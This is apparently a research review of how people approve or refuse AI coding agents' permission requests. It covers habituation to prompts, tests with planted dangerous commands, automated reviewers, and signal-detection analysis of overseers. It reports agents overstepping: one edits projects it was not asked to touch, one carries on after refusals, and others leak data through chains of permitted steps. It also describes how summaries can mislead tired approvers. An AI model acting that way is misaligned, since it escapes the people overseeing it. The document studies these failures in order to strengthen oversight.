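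There is some evidence that people want to see what an agent couldn't determine. The final interface in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used different symbols for requirements that the agent had met, contradicted or been unable to settle. One participant in their earlier test ranked the list of requirements highest because it showed what the agent couldn't find, and felt that the other summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". A blank space could mean either "The agent could not open this file" or "This file contains no contracts", which call for different actions from the approver.

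### What software practitioners say they weigh

Software practitioners say they use much of the information in these designs when they decide whether to approve a request. The table shows answers from the survey by Salerno and colleagues, whose interviews give some of the reasons for those answers.

| Feature of the request | What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
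| Isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deletes files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

An approver can judge whether an action fits the task only by comparing it with the request, so there is reason to show the two side by side. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action. One questions agents about deletions, prefers to do the justified ones personally, and relies on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how.

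Other habits would help little against a cumulative violation. About a third of respondents (31.8%) said they check the file named in a request, and 25.2% focus on the command or title. In the invoice case, they would find `report.csv` and a routine email. Nearly all respondents were comfortable with read-only access, which is a similar weakness because an agent must read the invoice rows before it can leak them. The agent needed to read the rows, and doing so was harmless until the agent combined it with permission to send email.

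Several interviewees had seen agents stay within their permissions and still do more than the user wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex's new approach respected the refusals. A prompt could address this by including earlier refusals in the history, for example "You refused a similar request at step 4".

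These are self-reports from volunteers who chose among fixed answers, and the strictest ones are probably exaggerated. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan let some participants set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that then went ahead despite exceeding the assigned task, participants had approved 133 when asked. These participants had no software background and were supervising a simulated day, so they may have cared less about the task than practitioners do about their own code. Still, the result suggests that people who want to decide each case themselves don't necessarily refuse the bad ones.

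### Whether the agent needs the data

When an agent requests personal data, the question narrows to whether the task requires that data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants chose the data they thought the assistant would need for certain tasks, and answered 20 questions about what it could share. In five of the questions, the researchers had added data that the task didn't require, such as a passport number for booking a domestic flight.

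Participants shared too much far more often than too little. None of them made the right decision about every item, and only 18.7% were right about at least 90% of them. They were careful with obviously sensitive data, and withheld social security numbers 46.3% of the time even when the task required them. But they overshared workspace names in 88.9% of cases, perhaps because they weren't sure what the names were for.

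The most useful result compares what participants believed about the data with what they did. Adding up the published answers gives these refusal rates:

| | Participant thought the agent needed it | Participant thought the agent didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Data the task didn't need | 22% refused | 63% refused |
| Data the task needed | 11% refused | 33% refused |

People shared about 78% of the data they wrongly believed the agent needed, but only 38% of the data they knew to be unnecessary. This suggests that a prompt should show what each item is for, as in "Passport number: the airline doesn't require this for domestic flights". It doesn't prove that such a prompt would reduce sharing, because Wu and colleagues didn't control what people believed, and those who spotted unnecessary data may have been more cautious in general. The 38% figure also means that some people will ignore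 even a clear statement.

The researchers first asked all participants about their privacy concerns, and each question about sharing came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Participants still overshared, which is more evidence that general warnings are a poor substitute for stating the relevant fact.

Wu and colleagues also built a model to predict each person's decisions so that an assistant could answer some requests for them. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% if it answered only the quarter of requests it was most confident about. Participants allowed 69% of the requests in this test, so approving everything would have been right that often. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right only 66.9% of the time.

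The larger problem is that the model treats whatever the user chose as correct. If people tend to share unnecessary data because they misunderstand the task, a model that accurately predicts their decisions will share it too. People chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data and 22.2% of financial data. A model can predict preferences like these, but whether a task needs a passport number depends on the task rather than on the user's preferences.

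### When the summary is wrong

A statement that connects an action to its history means the approver doesn't have to work out the connection, but it also gives them less reason to look for connections the software got wrong or missed. If the monitor fails to record that the agent copied the invoice rows, the prompt may describe `report.csv` as a file of totals, and the approver will have more reason to approve sending it than if the prompt showed only the file name.

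All the statements in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were correct, so its results show how the organised version performs at its best. A worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose that approvers always believe the statement and therefore miss every violation that it omits, while people with the log do as well as they did in the experiment. The log's catch rate was 67.5% and the organised version's was 75.8%, so the two would be equal when:

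- share of violations that the statement omits = 1 − 67.5 ÷ 75.8 = about 11%

With a complete record, the monitor silently missed 7 of 120 violations, or about 6%, so the organised version would do slightly better than the log. With part of the record withheld, the monitor failed to flag 36% of the cumulative violations. It presumably marked some of these as unknown, but if most of the unflagged violations appeared harmless, approvers who trusted the statement would do worse than those who read the log. This comparison is a little unfair to the organised version, because a gap in the record would also leave the log incomplete.

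Links to the evidence are supposed to prevent this, but people have to open them and understand what they find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks, and participants often missed it while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks, some never ran a test that could have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. Participants readily found faults when a check visibly failed. Similarly, in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, linked evidence left participants with the requirements interface no better at catching wrong answers and more confident in the ones they missed.

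A designer can make the statement easier to check by putting evidence beside it, such as the first few lines of the attachment in the invoice case, or the names of three files the agent moved in the shared drive case. The approver could then see a contradiction without opening anything, though three names would reveal little if the software picked files that didn't show it.

Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong and incomplete summaries. Some approvers could see the summary "No files from the contracts folder" above a log that records the agent moving 37 of those files to the shared drive. The share who refused would show whether people check the summary against the log or read only the summary.

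## What repeated prompts do to attention

A prompt such as "Deletes 37 contracts you asked to keep" works only if the approver reads it. Someone who has approved forty harmless deletions that day may press Allow on the next prompt without taking it in. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Habituation, fatigue and expectation

Habituation happens without any decision, and biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory that the brain compares what it sees with a stored model of what it saw before, and responds less when the two match. An approver who has seen the same grey box fifty times may therefore miss a new line in it. The response partly recovers after a break, or when the box looks different.

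Fatigue, in the sense of tiredness, makes people worse at reading both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Tired approvers need rest, which redesigning the prompt won't provide.

An alert approver may also have a good reason not to read prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes a harmful action, reading them all at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours for each harmful proposal found. That time may be worth more than preventing the harm. People learn from false alarms to expect harmless prompts, which is why researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. Removing needless prompts helps, but changing a prompt's colour does not.

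Vance and colleagues also distinguish habituation, which weakens attention, from habit, a learned action such as pressing Allow as soon as a box appears. "Approval fatigue", the usual name for the problem in agents, covers all of these, and few studies can separate them.

### Warnings that keep changing

In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed security warnings to 25 people in a brain scanner. Brain regions related to attention habituated more slowly when a warning kept changing its appearance. The most effective changes were adding a symbol, making the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom. In a second experiment, 80 people saw these versions on their own computers, and their mouse movements also suggested less habituation.

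The 2018 study followed 15 people over a five-day working week. They spent about half an hour a day in the scanner, rating how serious various images were, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 20 fixed warnings four times each, 20 others in four different versions, and 20 ordinary software screens that were new that day. Comparing the repeated images with the new ones allowed the researchers to separate habituation from tiredness.

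The brain's response to the warnings weakened within each session and from day to day. People's eyes settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for the changing warnings.

Participants in the scanner didn't have to make any decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week study on students' own phones. They built an app store, told the students that somebody else owned it, and asked them to install and rank three apps every weekday. Before each installation, a screen listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw about five of these screens a day.

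| Permission screen | Forbidden apps refused at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Kept changing its appearance | 87% | 76% |

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional screen lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7% if the screens always looked the same and by about 1.2% if their appearance changed. A participant who took part every day saw about 71 screens, and a 2.7% drop with each one would cut the odds of refusal to about a seventh of their starting value.

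The forbidden permission was on the screen every time, and the students knew it was forbidden, so missing facts and poor comprehension can't explain the decline. An approval prompt that states the right fact in plain words could fail in the same way.

Students may have refused less often partly because they learned to expect no harm, since nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it was equally true of the group with changing screens, whose refusals fell by only 11 points. As a rough guide, whatever caused that fall probably affected both groups, and the other 21 points in the fixed group reflect the repeated appearance. The researchers analysed only the apps with forbidden permissions, about a third of the total, so it is unclear whether the changing screens also made people refuse harmless apps more often.

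According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who become habituated to everyday notifications also pay less attention to security warnings that resemble them, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. In its three experiments, making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect. An agent's request to delete a folder usually looks like its request to run a test. Giving deletion requests their own layout would probably be better than changing every prompt at random, since people who answer dozens of prompts a day benefit from finding the same fact in the same place.

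### Medication alerts

Hospitals have struggled with repeated prompts for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may show an alert about an allergy, an unusual dose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Depending on the study, experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

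So a high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors have stopped paying attention. In one of the studies, by Wong and colleagues, prescribers overrode 93% of dose alerts, and the experts judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. That works out as follows for every 100 alerts:

- 83 that doctors rightly overrode
- 10 that they wrongly overrode
- 7 that they heeded

Doctors were right about most alerts because most didn't matter. But they heeded only 7 alerts, so they caught at most 7 of the 17 that mattered, or about 40%.

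*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards may both generate more alerts and tire nurses more, so the number of alerts may not be the cause.

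Some hospitals rank alerts by severity. In the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the reminders concerned less serious problems and a mandatory alert presumably leaves a doctor little choice. Still, the software displayed 52,146 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions. If an agent's harness interrupts people for such small benefits, they learn to ignore its prompts.

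*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the wider evidence, nevertheless found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts reduce errors. The evidence that they prevent harm to patients was weaker.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The difference fits that explanation, but plans are also easier to object to. Users may reject a plan because they want a better one, which is rarely a reason to reject a command that runs the tests.

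People's settings show more clearly that they want fewer prompts. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, run in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

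The decline resembles habituation, but tiredness or a growing expectation that every prompt was harmless could also have caused it. It may also reflect differences between people, if those who click quickly reached their fiftieth prompt before the planted command appeared. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the command's position.

Repetition within the session also can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some had probably stopped reading such prompts long before the study. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic followed good practice by not telling them that the study concerned permission prompts, but they knew that someone was evaluating them and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong.

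Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether the same person would catch the next one, or whether a near miss would make them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they did so about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, then after 50 prompts they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a routine one.

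The published counts also show how little these testers would have added to the automated reviewer:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. If either the testers or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

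Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in finding that prompts work badly. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any of the weaknesses above to explain easily, but its size in ordinary use is uncertain because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. On Anthropic's set of real cases, in which agents had overstepped while trying to help, the reviewer caught 83%.

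Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence. Among real sessions that its safety system flagged, the share containing a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm. In an outside test of attacks through planted instructions, none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with all permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer added.

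### Standing rules that still ask

Letting people decide in advance can reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan compared three designs with 113 people who supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. The first design prompted users to approve every action. In the second, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. In the third, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action before the day began.

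| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Set standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the people who set them blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

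Most of the rules were "ask", so people still had to decide on each request as it came up. All the study's requests for private data overreached, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate request, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more when asked. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so not seen those prompts, which would leave a more permissive group to answer them. But the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked, so this selection can't explain the weaker protection overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's study can't test that idea, and it compared whole designs that differed in several ways. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, although the results were similar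 without them.

Fewer prompts didn't produce more careful answers in the other groups either. People who saw ten prompts approved slightly more of the overreach than people who saw eighteen, although seven of their ten prompts were ones they should have refused. The study took about 11 minutes, so habituation had little time to build up. Showing people fewer prompts may matter more over a working day.

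The group asked to approve each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, catching about 60% of overreach while refusing about 6% of the actions the task required. Their prompts described everyday actions in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and more than a third of the actions overreached. People who have just refused one request have a reason to read the next, but a coding agent's user may go weeks without having to refuse anything.

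Yan suggests showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, how many prompts it will bring. After a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to that person but asking about anyone new. For reversible actions, it could start a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Choosing when to interrupt

An agent can also ask less often by combining several steps into one check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model to determine when a check will save time. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result looked wrong, these people usually searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

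The model adds up the expected cost of waiting from the last verified step, *i*, until a possible check after step *j*. If *p* is the chance that the agent gets a step right, the chance that the first error occurs at step *m* is:

- P(first error at *m*) = *p*(*i*+1) × *p*(*i*+2) × … × *p*(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*(*m*))

For each possible first error, the model adds the time to search up to step *m*, explain the correction and redo steps *m* to *j*, then weights the total by the probability of that error. It also counts the time for the check itself and the expected time for the rest of the task. It then works backwards from the end to find the schedule with the lowest total. Frequent checks waste time when the agent is reliable, but they save time when an early mistake would spoil everything after it.

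Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. The scheduled checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened them by about 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because people had to review only the latest steps.

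These results concern efficiency rather than safety. The simulated agent could always redo a faulty step, but an agent that deletes 37 contracts with no backup can't recover them. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in the costs, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent is.

The schedule also assumes an unreliable agent. Its accuracy was between 87.5% and 93% per step, so only about a third of its runs would have finished without an error. At 90% per step, people checking after every four steps would find a mistake 34% of the time, which gives them a good reason to look. At 99.9%, they would find one 0.4% of the time. A more reliable agent therefore needs fewer checks to save time, but people are also less likely to read each one carefully, and the remaining mistakes may be the ones that do the most damage.

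Participants weren't good at judging where checks were needed. Many thought shopping was trivial and expected few interruptions, but agents often failed at shopping tasks. A user who chooses how often to be asked may therefore choose badly, much as Yan's participants did with their rules.

### Automated review or a better job for the overseer

Anthropic's auto mode reduces repeated prompts by not asking people about routine actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. A fast filter checks most other actions, and a slower model reviews the ones the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone missed only 6.6% of real overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower model removes nearly all of those mistaken blocks but lets more overreach through. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks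 in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should redesign the work around what an overseer needs. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over, because people lose the skill to judge tasks they rarely do and lose track of what the system is doing when they rarely intervene.

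They also warn that approvals from tired people could make later systems worse. If a developer treats each approval as evidence that the action was good and trains the next model on it, that model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

Their remedies include the following:

- Ask people for their own view before showing them the agent's proposal.
- Let the agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all the changes together.
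- Require breaks, and rotate people between tasks.
- Have people regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it.
- Plant known errors among the agent's proposals, and give a person who misses one a break or more training.
- Don't let the person who benefits from an approval be the one who gives it.

Anthropic's planted command was in effect a single use of the fifth remedy. Planting errors regularly would also change what approvers expect, since they would know that some prompts deserve a refusal. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate staff. Several of the other remedies need a team, but a developer working alone can't rotate with anyone and is nearly always the person who benefits from the approval.

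The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, and limits on what agents may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its earlier post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

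Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues disagree about whether a person who has handed over routine review can still do the rest well. Anthropic compared its reviewer with people answering ordinary prompts. That is the right comparison for its present users, but it didn't test people with better prompts, regular breaks or practice at spotting bad commands. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that such measures help in other settings, but offer no experiment in which the measures bring an approver of agent actions close to 89%. They also concede that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Their strongest evidence concerns the loss of skill over months or years, which a single coding session can't measure.

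For routine commands, the evidence favours Anthropic's position. A prompt that people refuse only 5% of the time when the command is plainly dangerous gives little protection, and it makes them less likely to read the next one. Removing it would also take away little of the practice that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve, because users who click Allow without reading aren't exercising judgment.

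The case for automation is weaker when the right answer depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's instruction to keep the contracts and the agent's command to delete the archive, but not the list of the folder's contents, which the agent has read. It might block the deletion as irreversible, or allow it on the grounds that "delete the old files" covers it. If it passes the decision to the user, that prompt will be rare, which should reduce habituation. But in Yan's study, people whose prompts a model had filtered still approved nearly half of the overreach, so the prompt also has to show the user why to refuse.

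## Measuring whether a prompt lets people catch harmful actions

When a rewritten prompt raises the catch rate, people may have become better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or they may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as the same kind of task.

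### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every proposal gives the approver some impression of danger, and that the approver refuses when the impression is strong enough. Harmful proposals seem more dangerous on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some harmful ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two kinds of proposal appear to the approver. The criterion, c, measures how strong the impression has to be before the approver refuses:

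- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)
- c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

An approver who refuses 84% of harmful proposals and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. An approver who refuses 50% and 2%, respectively, also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about 1. The two distinguish harmful from harmless proposals about equally well, but the second is more willing to approve them. A negative c means the approver leans towards refusing.

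Approvers who know only what the bare prompt for the shared drive shows cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so their sensitivity (d′) is 0. Adding a red signal word could change only their response criterion (c), which is how readily they approve or refuse overall.

Overall accuracy can hide whether a reviewer's errors come from low sensitivity (d′) or a badly placed criterion (c). When Chen and colleagues gave language models longer accounts of an assistant's work, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% even though d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68. Over the same change, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Low sensitivity calls for a more capable reviewer, but fixing a badly placed criterion means changing how much proof the reviewer demands.

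People's criterion seems to depend on what they think is at stake. *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) describes experiments by Canfield and colleagues (2016) in which people who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate.

### Better judgement and more suspicion in the four interfaces

The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reported both kinds of error for each of its four interfaces, so one can calculate d′ and c from the published counts:

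| What the approver saw | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Description and exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, organised | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Volunteers with more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (sensitivity) and were also more willing to refuse requests in general (the criterion). The greater willingness to refuse accounts for most of the rise in the catch rate. If only the criterion had changed between the first row and the last, the catch rate would have reached 67%, with 21% of harmless requests refused. If only sensitivity had improved, it would have reached 55%.

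The extra suspicion wasn't a mistake in this experiment, because people with the short description were too trusting. Half of the requests were harmful, so the best value of c is 0 if both errors are equally bad.

The change in criterion is also more certain than the change in d′. The fall in c of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.84, while the rise in d′ of 0.52 has an interval from just below zero to 1.06. The difference in d′ between the log and the organised version is 0.17, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.69, so the experiment doesn't show that organising the facts improved the volunteers' judgement. These intervals treat all the answers as independent, but each volunteer answered 12 times, so the true intervals are probably wider.

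In Yan's study of standing rules, people whose prompts were screened by a model blocked slightly less overreach than people who approved every action. But 96.9% of required actions went through with screening, compared with 94.1% without it. The rates for overreach and required actions give a d′ of about 1.96 with screening and 1.81 without, and a c of 0.88 with screening and 0.66 without, where a higher c means more permissive. The screened design may have blocked less only because it was more permissive. These values describe the person and the model together, since the model allowed some of the required actions itself.

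### Why pooled figures are approximate

All these values come from many people's pooled answers, and because z is nonlinear, the d′ of a group can differ from the average d′ of its members. Suppose two approvers both have a d′ of about 2. One is suspicious and refuses 98% of harmful proposals and 50% of harmless ones. The other is trusting and refuses 50% of harmful proposals and 2% of harmless ones. Together they refuse 74% of harmful proposals and 26% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. An interface that made people's criteria more alike would therefore raise the pooled d′ even if nobody's judgement had improved.

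Calculating d′ for each person separately doesn't work well with so few answers. A volunteer who gets all 12 decisions right has a catch rate of 100% and a false refusal rate of 0%, and z is infinite for both. Researchers usually adjust the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction:

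- corrected rate = (number refused + 0.5) ÷ (number shown + 1)

With six harmful and six harmless requests, the perfect volunteer then gets a d′ of 2.93. Another common rule replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2 × number shown) and gives 2.77. A better method is a regression on all the answers that allows for differences between people and between scenarios. If the regression is a probit model, its coefficient for "this proposal is harmful" estimates d′.

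### One harmful action in a thousand

Agents rarely propose something harmful half of the time. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and that people do as well as the volunteers with the organised facts. In 100,000 proposals:

- correct refusals = 100 × 75.8% = about 76
- needless refusals = 99,900 × 14.2% = about 14,200

About one refusal in 188 is then correct, compared with one in 186 for both the short description and the log. So a refusal is about as informative with the worst interface as with the best. The better interface makes approval more informative, because an approved action is harmful about one time in 3,500, compared with one in 1,700 for the short description.

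Whether so many needless refusals are worthwhile depends on the two costs. In signal detection theory, the best criterion is:

- best c = ln(harmless proposals per harmful one ÷ relative cost of a missed harm) ÷ d′

With 999 harmless proposals for each harmful one and a d′ of 1.77, a c of 0.19 is best when allowing a harmful action is about 720 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If a needless refusal wastes a minute, a missed harm would have to waste about 12 hours. Recreating 37 contracts could easily take longer than that, but undoing a bad edit to a draft would not.

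The rarity of flawed work also changes how one should judge suspicious reviewers. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half the work is flawed, giving their models a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same calculation, if one item in 1,000 is flawed, a missed error must be about 15,000 times as bad.

When harm is rare, lowering the false refusal rate does the most to make refusals reliable. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and approvers catch 75.8% of harmful actions, they could refuse only about one harmless proposal in 1,300 for half of their refusals to be correct. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code is much closer to this rate, wrongly blocking about one ordinary action in 250. At the same rate of harm, about one in 92 of its blocks would be correct with its fast filter alone, and about one in six with the slower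 model added. The second figure uses a catch rate of 83%, which was measured on only 52 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

### People miss what they rarely see

Research on visual search suggests that human approvers' error rates depend on how common harm is, although the calculation for them assumes otherwise. When people in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) looked for a target among other objects, they missed 7% of targets if half the images contained one and 30% if 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

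*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, meaning they became much less willing to report a target. Their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The direction of the criterion shift is much better established than its size, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that unimpressive results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

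If rarity shifts approvers' criterion as much as the misses in the 2005 experiment imply, and d′ stays at 1.77, the catch rate with the organised facts would fall from 76% to about 40%, and the false refusal rate from 14% to about 2%. Refusals would be more reliable, with about one in 55 correct, but more than half of the harmful actions would go through.

People may miss very rare items even more often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of these figures, found that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players seemed to respond to how often each particular item appeared.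 Harmful proposals also come in many kinds, so even if one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a particular kind, such as deleting files that the agent itself moved earlier, may come up once in 50,000.

These results may not fully apply to approvers, who read a few lines of text instead of searching a crowded image. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and they describe a road-hazard experiment in which the effect appeared only with feedback. Approvers get biased feedback, because they see that a harmless action worked but may not discover a harmful one for weeks. That could teach them that allowing actions is safe, though nobody seems to have measured this.

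The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for agents' overseers might also work by making people more suspicious in general, so an employer who introduces them should measure needless refusals too. Inattention may be another cause of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of the rare ones to wandering thoughts.

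### How many answers a test needs

The organised facts cut harmful approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, but the experiment was too small to show that this wasn't chance. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is:

- harmful trials per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 32.5% and p₂ = 24.2%, each group needs about 460 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a two-sided 5% significance level. The experiment had 120 per group, which gave it about a 30% chance.

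The formula treats every answer as if it came from a different person. Somebody who approves one harmful request is more likely to approve the next, so repeated answers add less information. Multiplying the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ corrects for this, where m is the number of harmful trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With six trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 920 harmful trials per group, or about 153 people, but the experiment had 20 people per group.

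Showing that a prompt improves judgement is harder than showing that it reduces harmful approvals. Detecting a difference in d′ between 1.60 and 1.77 would take about 2,300 harmful and 2,300 harmless trials per group, even if all the answers were independent. Detecting a large effect, such as the difference between the short description and the organised facts (55.0% against 24.2%), takes only about 36 harmful trials per group. Researchers with little money should first test whether adding a missing fact helps, and leave small layout changes until later.

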